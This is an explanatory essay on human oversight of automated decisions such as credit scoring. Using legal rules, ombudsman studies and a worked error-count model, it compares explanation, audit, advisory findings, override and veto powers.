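# Explanation-Only Oversight and Override Authority in the Oversight of AI Decisions

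## Explaining, auditing, recommending and overriding: how the designs differ

Human oversight of AI decisions means having people monitor what an automated system decides and respond when it goes wrong. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, employment offices to sort job seekers, and online platforms to remove posts. European law now requires some form of oversight for many of these uses. Oversight arrangements differ widely, however. Under explanation-only oversight, people can learn why the system decided as it did, examine its record and criticise it, but the decision stands. Under override authority, a person can reverse the decision or stop it before it takes effect.

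People who study oversight disagree about whether explanation-only oversight or override authority works better. Some hold that oversight without the power to reverse decisions is ineffective, because the decision-maker can ignore criticism. Others think explanation and audit can be enough if the decision-maker has reason to listen. Sceptics consider human override itself a weak safeguard, because people with the final say miss many of the machine's errors and add some of their own. Much of this disagreement is about facts, and comparing the powers side by side makes it easier to follow.

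### Five powers over one refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan online, and the bank refuses her after its software estimates that she is unlikely to repay. The refusal is a mistake because the software counted a debt she paid off years ago.

The weakest form of oversight gives the applicant only a right to an explanation, which she exercises herself after the refusal. She may learn that her application failed because of the old debt, and she can take that information to another lender or a complaints body. But the explanation alone does not change the refusal, even if she disagrees with the reasons given.

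EU law adds a right of review to the explanation. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, in the text published by the Council of the EU, an applicant whom a lender has assessed by automated means can ask for a clear account of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and request a review of the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. Member states have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026, the date given in Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a blog on financial regulation. The lender conducts the review, however, and the applicant cannot require it to change its decision.

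Explanations can also lack detail. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a woman asked the German credit agency SCHUFA about the data behind a lender's decision to turn her down. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. The lender could not have supplied them either, because, as the court observed, a lender generally does not have that information.

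An audit examines decisions after the fact and ends in a report, leaving the decisions unchanged. The bank's own risk staff, a regulator, or an outside researcher with access to the records may carry it out. An auditor who pulls two thousand refusals may notice something no single applicant could, such as the software counting repaid debts again and again. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, place this work in a "systemic" layer of oversight, and give the example of monitoring fairness between groups across many decisions. If the auditor objects, the bank may adjust or retrain the software, which helps later applicants but not the woman with the old debt. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that periodic review acts on the process that produces decisions, and comes too late for the decision under review. They add that this does not depend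 on how much time has passed. If the bank holds back a week's refusals until someone has reviewed the batch, the reviewer can still change each one.

In a non-binding finding, a reviewer concludes that a particular refusal was wrong and tells the lender, who may decline to follow. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, begins this way. The consumer-advice site Debt Camel explains that an adjudicator or investigator first gives a view that binds nobody, and either side can then ask for an ombudsman. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6283666*, for example, the investigator rejected a customer's complaint against a lender, the customer disagreed, and the case went to an ombudsman, who issued a provisional decision in March 2026. A lender that rejects an investigator's view knows that an ombudsman may impose the same result,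 so high compliance at the first stage would be weak evidence of how lenders treat advice that cannot lead to a binding decision.

The ombudsman at the second stage holds an override, the power to replace the decision in a particular case without the decision-maker's consent. Under *DISP 3.6 Determination by the Ombudsman*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, an ombudsman settles a complaint by what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. If the complainant accepts the determination in time, it binds both sides even if the lender disagrees, but it binds neither if she rejects it. The bank can also give an override to a senior credit officer, who could read the file, see that the debt was repaid and grant the loan.

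A veto stops a decision before it takes effect. A loan officer with a veto, for example, would see a refusal before the applicant does and could stop the letter from going out. The applicant still wouldn't have a loan, because someone would have to decide to lend. Vetoes are therefore more useful when the danger is an action, such as a payment or a drug order, than when it is a refusal.

Baum and Laux distinguish two designs that people often lump together. Under required approval, which they compare to a gate, no refusal goes out until the officer signs it. Under a power to step in, which they compare to a switch, refusals go out automatically unless she stops them. When the officer is busy, applications pile up under the first design and mistaken refusals go out under the second.

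Timing also matters in UK data-protection law. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person took a "meaningful" part in a decision. Under its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must be involved in every decision before the organisation applies it and must have the authority to alter it, so spot checks do not count. In one example from the guidance, a bank's algorithm decides whether to offer customers higher credit limits, and staff look only at the cases that customers challenge. The bank fails the test, even though its staff may be able to reverse any decision a customer challenges.

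### Formal authority and usable authority

The powers described so far are formal. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's economic model, a subordinate investigates some projects and recommends one. The superior can always overrule him, but learning about the projects herself takes effort. If she has made that effort, she picks the project she prefers; otherwise she accepts his recommendation, because an uninformed choice could turn out worse. Accepting is rational as long as their aims overlap enough, but it gives the subordinate control over every case she has not looked into, and she will leave more cases unexamined as her caseload grows.

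If loan software takes the subordinate's place, an officer who must sign off on 200 refusals a day but has time to study only 20 has formal authority over all 200 and real authority over only those 20.

The CJEU reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions, which was formally true. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that where the score plays such a determining role, producing it already counts as an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The judges noted that the companies could otherwise have escaped the rules on automated decisions by dividing the work between them.

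Usable authority here means a formal power that its holder has the time, information and freedom to exercise. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes two cases in which reviewers lacked it for different reasons. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no formal power to alter how the algorithm applied. In Poland, job-centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. However, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The advisers had much more formal authority than Ofqual's group, but this may have made little difference to a job seeker in the wrong category.

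Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework. They ask whether the overseer is able to act, which includes permission, skill and willingness, and separately whether the intervention is feasible given the time, effort and cost involved. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for effective oversight that also go well beyond the formal power to intervene. They also note that people who rely too heavily on a system may fail to detect its errors at all. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Experimenters have studied it in radiologists, among others.

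The ICO describes a recruitment process in which a hiring manager weighs up the strong candidates properly but rejects a weak one with a click because of a low automated score. Both decisions have a manager's name on them, so it can be hard to tell from outside which one involved meaningful human review. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

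### Counting errors fixed and decisions spoiled

Whether the power to reverse an AI decision does any good depends on how often its holder is right.

Suppose that a lender's software makes N decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer sees a share s of the decisions. Her catch rate, c, is the share of the wrong decisions she looks at that she recognises as wrong. Her false-alarm rate, f, is the share of the correct decisions she looks at that she wrongly judges to be mistakes. The underlying idea comes from signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to the monitoring of AI systems. The last ingredient is uptake, the share of her objections that lead to a changed decision. It can differ between true objections and false ones. For a binding override it is 100% for both. Then:

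Errors fixed = N × e × s × c × (uptake of true objections)

Correct decisions spoiled = N × (1 − e) × s × f × (uptake of false objections)

In a hypothetical example, a lender refuses 10,000 loans, 5% of them wrongly, and a reviewer sees 20% of the refusals, of which 100 are wrong and 1,900 are correct. With a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, she raises 60 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones. If her objections are binding, she fixes 60 errors and makes 95 new ones, so total errors rise by 35.

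A reviewer who catches most of the wrong decisions, and misjudges only one correct decision in twenty, still makes the overall results worse. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so even this small false-alarm rate introduces more errors than she removes.

If she can only advise, and the lender accepts 70% of her true objections and 20% of her false ones, her advice corrects 42 errors and introduces 19, so errors fall by 23. The table also includes a lender who accepts 10% of her objections, whether true or false, and repeats the calculations for a reviewer whose false-alarm rate is 1%.

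| False-alarm rate | What happens to objections | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Binding override | 60 | 95 | +35 |
| 5% | Lender accepts 70% of true, 20% of false | 42 | 19 | −23 |
| 5% | Lender accepts 10% of all | 6 | 9.5 | +3.5 |
| 1% | Binding override | 60 | 19 | −41 |
| 1% | Lender accepts 70% of true, 20% of false | 42 | 3.8 | about −38 |
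| 1% | Lender accepts 10% of all | 6 | 1.9 | about −4 |

With these figures, the override reduces errors only if the false-alarm rate is below about 3.2%, and it beats the discerning lender only if the rate is below about 1.2%. The share of decisions under review does not affect either threshold, because more review of the same quality only increases the size of the gain or loss.

A stricter reviewer is not necessarily a better one. In the signal-detection model, an overseer steps in once she has enough evidence to justify it, and she can set that threshold high or low. Lowering it tends to raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. If our reviewer became more suspicious and caught 80% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, her overrides would add a net 110 errors. Automation bias makes a reviewer less likely to step in. If she accepts everything, her catch rate and false-alarm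 rate are both zero, so her power to override neither adds nor prevents errors.

Overall uptake is also a poor guide to whether advice is working, because it doesn't show which objections the lender accepts. The discerning lender in the 5% case changes 61 decisions in response to 155 objections, an uptake of 39%. A lender who accepted 39% of all objections at random would have the same uptake but end up with about 14 more errors than before.

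The formula treats all errors as equally bad. A wrongful refusal denies an applicant her loan, while a wrongful override lends money to someone who probably cannot repay it, and there is no reason those harms should be equal. If a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.6 times as bad, the override that added 35 errors did more good than harm. The formula also assumes that the reviewer sees a representative sample of cases. People who were wrongly refused may be more likely to complain, and if 300 of the 2,000 cases she reviewed were wrong instead of 100, the same reviewer's overrides would reduce errors by 95.

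It also counts only the decisions in front of the reviewer, which understates the value of audits. Suppose an audit leads the bank to repair its handling of repaid debts, and the share of wrong refusals falls from 5% to 4%. That would prevent 100 errors in the next 10,000 refusals, more than any reviewer in the table prevents, but the woman whose case prompted the complaint would still have no loan.

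### Where the positions part

People who think oversight needs the power to reverse decisions expect decision-makers to follow few advisory findings. If lenders follow only 10% of findings, even a very good reviewer achieves little by advising. Those who think explanation and audit can be enough expect decision-makers to follow findings, and preferably the right ones. So it matters a great deal whether institutions act on findings they are free to ignore.

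In the formula, catch rate and false-alarm rate measure how well people use the final say. Sceptics about override expect the catch rate to be low, or the false-alarm rate to be too high given the number of correct decisions under review. Low uptake and poor judgement can also occur together, and then neither advice nor orders will help much.

Power over the outcome may also change what the reviewer gets to see. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may tell a superior less if she can overrule him and their aims are far enough apart, because he worries about what she will do once she is well informed. When their aims are close, her authority can encourage him to tell her more. Suppose a bank's lending team starts writing less detailed files once the reviewer can reverse its decisions, and her catch rate drops from 60% to 40% as a result. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, her overrides would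 cut errors by 21, while advice based on the fuller files would have cut them by about 38. However, reviewers without power over the outcome don't always get the full file either. The woman in the SCHUFA case had no power to change her score, and the company still withheld the weights from her.

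## The case that a reviewer must be able to reverse the decision

The woman who was refused a loan over a debt she had already repaid wants the loan, and neither an explanation nor an audit will get it for her. People who believe oversight requires the power to reverse decisions base their argument on this problem. In their view, if nobody can change the refusal, the bank's reviewers are only spectators. They add that spectators can do harm, because their presence lets the bank claim that a person checked its decisions.

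Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that ethics statements and impact assessments for AI research with military uses produce a good deal of knowledge about risk but give nobody the authority to stop a harmful transfer. A university that turns down military funding is left worse off, while less scrupulous competitors gain. A file that records "due consideration" can also take the place of a changed decision, which they call laundering.

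The paper also offers a small model, though it is less persuasive than the paper's account of incentives. When n people share responsibility for stopping a harmful use, the enforceable fraction of that responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the probability that each additional person cooperates. With the paper's default values of six people and an α of 0.95, the fraction is about 13%. A binding veto raises it to 100%, but only by assumption, and the model has no term for mistaken vetoes.

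### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* contains a more careful version of the position. Sterz, Baum and colleagues assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. She needs the self-control to decide on a course of action and carry it out. She also needs fitting intentions, because someone who does not want to do the job properly will not reduce much risk. Different settings call for different amounts of each.

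The first three are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility, so an observer who could not change a refusal is not to blame for it, whatever her job title.

The requirement that an overseer have causal power counts against explanation-only oversight. A mere observer lacks this power because she can only watch the harm happen. So does a person with "pseudo-options", who seems able to influence the system but cannot really make a difference. The paper's examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace where, by default, nobody takes the overseer's actions into account. An unattractive option, such as a button that would halt a whole production line, still counts as real. By that standard, the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides had a real option, while those whose managers prohibited overrides had something close to a pseudo-option.

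The best-known case of reviewers lacking causal power is probably Ofqual's advisory group, which could not change the algorithm used to set school grades in England in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm drew on each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds fared disproportionately badly. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

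The EDPS treats the episode as symbolic oversight, which seems a fair description of the advisory group's position. The episode is weaker evidence that a veto would have helped. Teachers often predict generously, so a grade below a teacher's prediction is not necessarily wrong, and nobody knows whether the group would have used a veto well. The statisticians' trouble was partly that they could not get access to the model on terms acceptable to them. Ofqual also dropped the algorithm's grades four days after publishing the A-level results, under pressure from protesting students who had no formal power over it.

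### A right to contest the decision

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation is the remedy most people harmed by an algorithm want, since those people often want the decision undone. An explanation also leaves the next step to individuals who may have little time, money or expertise to take it. But Edwards and Veale did not conclude that every decision needs a human who can override it. They put more hope in other parts of data-protection law, including duties to assess a system's risks before using it.

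In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban drew on the due process tradition to argue that people should be able to challenge significant AI decisions through procedures set out in law.

A right to contest belongs to the applicant, and using it obliges someone to hear her but, unlike an override, does not itself change the decision. The right is worth little if the person who hears her has no authority to change the decision, because the hearing is then one more pseudo-option. It is also worth little without an explanation, since the woman cannot object that she repaid the debt until she learns that the bank counted it.

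*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) treats controllability, authority and contestability as three separate tests of human involvement. Crick is a scientific adviser to the UK government, writing in a personal capacity. A bank could give its credit officer a working override and still fail the applicant, who may never find out that software played a part in her refusal.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

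European data-protection law comes close to requiring that a reviewer be able to reverse the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them on the basis of contract or consent, the person affected has the right to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. The EU's data-protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that oversight must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision".

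*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that under rules of this kind, human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and is also something organisations must provide to comply. For example, a credit officer who properly considers an application before the bank decides may take the decision outside the restriction, while one who reviews it after a complaint is part of the remedy.

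The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit list of powers. Under Article 14(4), providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which Sterz, Baum and colleagues criticise as a source of legal uncertainty. They also find little in the article that corresponds to fitting intentions. These powers belong to staff of the organisation using the system. The person affected cannot invoke them, and Article 86 instead gives her a right to an explanation.

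These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four articles, and under Article 22A a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That wording does not include authority to change the decision, a criterion that comes from the ICO's draft guidance. Under Article 22D, a minister can also declare by regulation that the human involvement in some class of cases is or is not meaningful. While the bill was before Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it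 would remove the existing right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where the decision uses especially sensitive data.

In place of that right, people have safeguards under Article 22C, which have applied since 5 February 2026. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists them as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. But Huq points out that they do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. An applicant can therefore lose her Article 22C right to contest a decision because an official had the authority to change it, which leaves her worse off if the official barely looked at it.

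Organisations may also fail to recognise that their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many who automate recruitment are probably making such decisions. According to the legal site Chambers, the employers were unaware of this and of the safeguards they owed to candidates.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. On automated decisions, it wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick). It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available, which is the most important condition here.

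The committee also proposes requiring approval before high-risk systems are deployed, which amounts to a veto. But Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that nothing changes unless the government accepts the proposals. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports that the deadline for a response passed with no commitments. Critics could cite the committee's own experience as a reason to distrust non-binding findings.

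California's privacy regulator uses a test much like the European one in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A human counts as involved only if she can interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has "the authority to make or change the decision".

SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires corroboration instead. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog essay that draws on law firms' analyses, describes the requirement. From 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire someone must have a human reviewer support the output with other information, such as interviews with witnesses or the worker's personnel records. The employer has to set the output aside if the reviewer finds nothing to back it up, or concludes that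 it is wrong, misleading or missing information.

This lets the reviewer veto the use of the score, which the employer cannot use until somebody has found evidence for it. It does not obviously give her authority over the dismissal itself, since an employer with other grounds could presumably go ahead. The worker learns about the automated system from a notice sent afterwards.

### How much power the argument supports

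The argument from the four conditions establishes that some causal power is necessary, but it does so partly by definition. If effective oversight means that the overseer herself reduces a risk, she needs some means of reducing it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues acknowledge that one could choose other aims for oversight, such as accountability. An auditor who establishes that a bank has been counting repaid debts makes the bank easier to hold to account, even if she cannot grant anyone a loan.

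A reviewer can also have causal power without making the final decision. Their definition requires a "sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world, and that connection can run through other people. Even an ombudsman who issues a binding order for a lender to pay needs the lender's staff, or a court, to carry it out. Sahoo and colleagues count the International Atomic Energy Agency among their precedents for veto power, though they say it cannot impose sanctions. It inspects nuclear sites, reports violations and refers them to the UN Security Council. If the agency has causal power, so does a reviewer whose findings a lender nearly always follows.

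Defenders of override reasonably reply that a reviewer who can only persuade may fail when the stakes are high. A lender will readily correct a typing error if the correction costs it nothing. It has much less reason to accept a finding that thousands of its refusals were wrong, and a reviewer without override power can't make it do so. But this is a prediction, and researchers can test it by checking how often organisations follow non-binding findings, such as outside rulings on removed posts under the EU's Digital Services Act.

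The other weakness is that causal power, though necessary, is not sufficient for oversight, because a reviewer also needs epistemic access. Huq's legal argument rests on a case that illustrates this, although it does not involve AI. In the 1970s a newly elected council in Tameside, in the north of England, decided to keep its selective grammar schools. The education secretary had a statutory power to overrule councils that acted unreasonably, and he used it. When the dispute reached the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered that the minister had not informed himself properly. The minister knew that teachers were threatening not to help select pupils, but had not established whether the council could manage without them.

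Huq argues that officials who lean heavily on an AI recommendation should have to inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. The courts would enforce this duty only lightly, because they step in only where no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

Reviewers may also leave their power to override unused. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". After this was reported, Amazon said that supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles recounts that one Baltimore warehouse with a full-time staff of about 2,500 dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year. Those figures don't show how many of the dismissals were mistaken or how often a supervisor stepped in, so the existence of an override is weak evidence of effective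 oversight. Sterz, Baum and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may let an output stand if she must file a report after each override and fears she could not justify it. Experiments give further reason to doubt that people use the final say well.

### Vetoes open to appeal

If reviewers with the power to reverse decisions make mistakes, someone else could review their decisions. Sahoo and colleagues propose this for committees that they want universities to set up to block military uses of research. In their example, a committee of eight needs five votes for a veto and has thirty days to decide. Researchers could appeal to an independent board on the grounds that the committee made a procedural error, got the facts wrong, misapplied the thresholds set in advance or acted disproportionately. The committee would also review each veto every year and could set conditions for lifting it. The purpose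 is to stop a veto from becoming permanent suppression.

The same idea applies to single decisions, with some loss. In the loan example, the reviewer's binding overrides fixed 60 errors and spoiled 95 correct decisions. Suppose the lender appeals every override, and an independent panel undoes 80% of the mistaken ones and 10% of the sound ones. Then 54 corrections survive and 19 spoiled decisions remain, so total errors fall by 35 instead of rising by 35, as they did without appeals. The panel filters the reviewer's objections much as the discerning lender did when the reviewer could only advise. Because the lender no longer does the filtering, this also answers the worry that it will reject whatever is expensive.

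The result then depends on how well the panel judges the overrides. If it undid half of them regardless of merit, 30 corrections and 47.5 spoiled decisions would remain, and the lender would still have done better with no reviewer. A panel also takes time. A university committee that issues a few vetoes a year has time to deliberate, but a lender's panel would have 155 overrides to review, and the woman with the repaid debt would have to wait for her loan while the panel deliberated.

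## The case that explanation and audit can be enough

If a reviewer grants the woman with the repaid debt her loan, the bank's software may still count a repaid debt against someone else the next day. People who think explanation and audit can be enough argue that many automated mistakes share a cause, which the bank controls. They think a reviewer does the most good by finding that cause, publishing the evidence and making the bank answer for what it does next, which requires access to the records but not the power to grant loans.

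Supporters of explanation-only oversight argue that a bank will usually act on a sound finding if it has something to lose by ignoring it. A power to reverse decisions then adds little, and it has drawbacks of its own.

### Four ways a finding can change a decision

A reviewer without the power to override a decision can try persuasion. She shows the lender that the applicant repaid the debt, and the lender, which wants customers who repay, reconsiders. In *Coercion, Cooperation and Control*, Hertogh (2001) identified three barriers to lasting change after a ruling by a Dutch court or the Dutch national ombudsman. Officials may find the ruling unclear, it may depart too far from policies they are committed to, or they may react defensively. Persuasion therefore needs a clear finding, a correction the lender can accept and someone senior who will listen. ACUS, a US federal body that advises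 on administrative procedure, observed that the most successful ombudsmen in federal agencies had generally been senior people with direct access to agency leadership.

Publicity can influence a decision-maker who is not persuaded. The Canadian ombudsman André Marin, in remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, called the ability to blow the whistle publicly the "big stick" behind mere recommendations. Publicity works only if the decision-maker cares what the audience thinks and the reviewer controls publication. In *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, the watchdog group POGO found that five major US agencies had met none of their duties under a 2019 law to report on auditors' recommendations.

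A finding can also become evidence for a court or regulator that has the power to act. This requires a legal duty the lender may have broken, enough detail to show the breach, and an authority willing to take the case. A lender that expects these conditions to be met may settle before anyone sues.

Feedback from a review is meant to improve later cases. The *Compliance Manual* of England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman tells staff to look for root causes, so that other people do not suffer from the same fault. This works only if the reviewer sees enough cases to notice a pattern and her findings reach people who can repair the system. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on relationships between people, such as the professionals who use an AI system and its developers, as well as on how one person interacts with the machine.

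In the loan example, the audit that led to a repair prevented 100 errors, while the best override prevented 41. An audit like that therefore prevents more errors on average if the bank is more than 41% likely to act on it. The audit's advantage disappears if the mistakes have no common cause, because then there is nothing to repair.

### Why withhold the power to override?

A bank could have both the audit and the override, so supporters of explanation-only oversight also need reasons not to let the reviewer override decisions.

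A reviewer who can override a bank's lending decisions becomes partly responsible for its lending, so when she later audits it she will be judging her own decisions. Lending staff may also take less care if they know that someone will catch their mistakes, and when a bad decision gets through, they and the reviewer can blame each other. If she can only advise, a bank that rejects her advice has nobody else to blame. These are good reasons not to give both jobs to one person, but weaker reasons for giving the override to nobody, since a separate appeals officer could hold it while the auditor stays independent.

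The argument from scale is that one software fix can prevent thousands of wrong decisions that would otherwise have to be reversed one by one, and it also helps people who never complain. But it helps people the bank has already refused only if the bank reopens their cases.

Supporters also argue that a mistaken reviewer does less damage if she can only advise, as happened in the loan example when a discerning lender filtered her objections. This benefit depends on the lender rejecting the mistaken objections rather than the sound ones, and research on ombudsmen gives some reason to doubt that organisations do this.

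### Why public bodies follow ombudsmen

An ombudsman investigates complaints, usually against public bodies, and recommends remedies. Most public-sector ombudsmen cannot force anyone to follow their recommendations. They are the most developed example of oversight through non-binding findings.

Compliance with ombudsman recommendations is high. *The response from Scottish health boards to complaint investigations* (McBurnie, Williams and Coulter-Smith, 2023) reports that in 2020–21 health bodies completed 91% of the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's recommendations by the target date or within three months of it, though only 49% by the date itself. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Implementation of Recommendations* reports that Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman checked 73 recommendations that agencies had accepted and found that they had fully or partly implemented 67. That figure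 leaves out recommendations the agencies rejected at the start, and partial implementation can fall well short of what the ombudsman asked for.

The English local government ombudsman has likewise said that councils comply in the vast majority of cases, but a small number of people never received their remedy. Local Government Lawyer's *LGO calls for ways to assure redress where its recommendations are ignored* reports that the ombudsman asked for ideas on how to deal with these cases. Some refusals can drag on, and in May 2013 one council met to consider the ombudsman's fourth report on the council's dispute with a company called Nestwood. Local Government Lawyer's *Are local authorities bound by Ombudsman recommendations* reports that a councillor suggested a total payment of £50,000, based on what the council could afford.

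The reasons organisations comply matter as much as how often they do. McBurnie and colleagues interviewed staff at the Scottish ombudsman and three health boards, and found that the main reason for compliance was "capitulation", which means complying without necessarily understanding or agreeing. Board staff were frustrated that the ombudsman communicated so little during investigations, especially when the two sides disagreed about clinical judgement. The Dutch ombudsman that Hertogh studied discussed cases and draft recommendations with the agency concerned, and agency staff welcomed this because they could make sure the recommendations were workable.

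The claim that a mistaken adviser does little damage is weaker if the lender usually yields to objections. Suppose the lender gives in to 91% of the reviewer's objections, whether they are right or wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer adds about 32 errors, nearly as many as with a binding override. The case for explanation-only oversight can rely on both near-universal compliance and the lender's good judgement only if the reviewer is nearly always right.

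A reviewer's skill may also matter less than politics. *The impact of supreme audit institutions and ombudsmen* (Van Acker and Bouckaert, 2019) examined 14 cases in Belgium and the Netherlands, ten of them involving national audit offices. Coalition agreements and politicians' attempts to save face explained implementation better than the quality of the investigation process did. Fourteen cases are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the Scottish interviews better than an explanation based on persuasion.

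Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is different because a lender must obey its final decision if the customer accepts it. The difference makes sense, since a parliamentary committee can question a government department that ignores an ombudsman, but private lenders do not usually answer to Parliament. The binding decision gives the woman a much firmer remedy, but it settles only her complaint. Other applicants still depend on the lender or its regulator to fix the software.

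### Having to give reasons

An organisation that is free to refuse a recommendation often still has to explain why. In the UK, a public body that rejects a recommendation from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman is expected to give its reasons, and the ombudsman can judge whether they are adequate. The ombudsman can also send a special report to Parliament, whose committees may summon the body to defend its refusal. Canadian public bodies have a similar duty to give reasons, according to the European Ombudsman's *Can a public body refuse to give reasons*.

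The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Giving Reasons* (1995) why a duty to give reasons can constrain a decision-maker who keeps the final say. A reason is usually more general than the decision it supports. If a bank says it refused an applicant because she has an unpaid debt of £2,000, it implies that it would treat other applicants with the same debt the same way. The bank can depart from that commitment, but it then owes an explanation.

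How much an explanation constrains a bank depends on how specific and accurate it is. "Your score was too low" commits the bank to very little. A plausible explanation that doesn't match how the software reached its result commits the bank to a rule it isn't following. A single applicant has no way to notice the mismatch, but an auditor who can compare thousands of explanations with the decisions they explain might.

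The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require the organisation to reconsider. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. It isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help a loan applicant even if a loan officer signed the refusal.

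Few people may be able to use the right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties but not Article 86, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Under the amendment, however, operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed duties begin generally come under the Act only if the design changes significantly after that point. An applicant whose bank uses older software may therefore have to rely on data-protection law.

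*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer federation BEUC, treats explanation as a step towards enforcement. It proposes that people first ask for an explanation under Article 86 and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to a regulator under Article 85. It relies on the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, in which an algorithm had rated a woman as not creditworthy enough for a phone contract. The company cited trade secrecy, among other defences, but the EU's Court of Justice required it to explain the procedure and principles it had actually used to profile her. BEUC expects the threat of complaints to deter companies from using unfair criteria, though it offers no measurements of this effect. It also warns that without clear guidelines the right to explanation could become a formality.

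### Two studies of public audits

Field research on public spending provides evidence that audits change behaviour. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Before construction began, 283 of them, in randomly chosen subdistricts, learned that the government audit agency was certain to audit their project. The others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug core samples from the finished roads, estimated the actual cost of materials and labour, and compared it with what each village claimed to have spent. Telling villages they would be audited reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, to just under 20% of the total.

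The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so most of the improvement must have come from what officials expected the auditors to do. Prosecutions were rare, and the auditors mostly found procedural faults that could not have proved a crime. But the auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings. Officials caught stealing often had to return the money in public, and a village could lose future projects. The audits probably worked more through fear of shame and lost funding than through fear of prison. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some corruption took another form.

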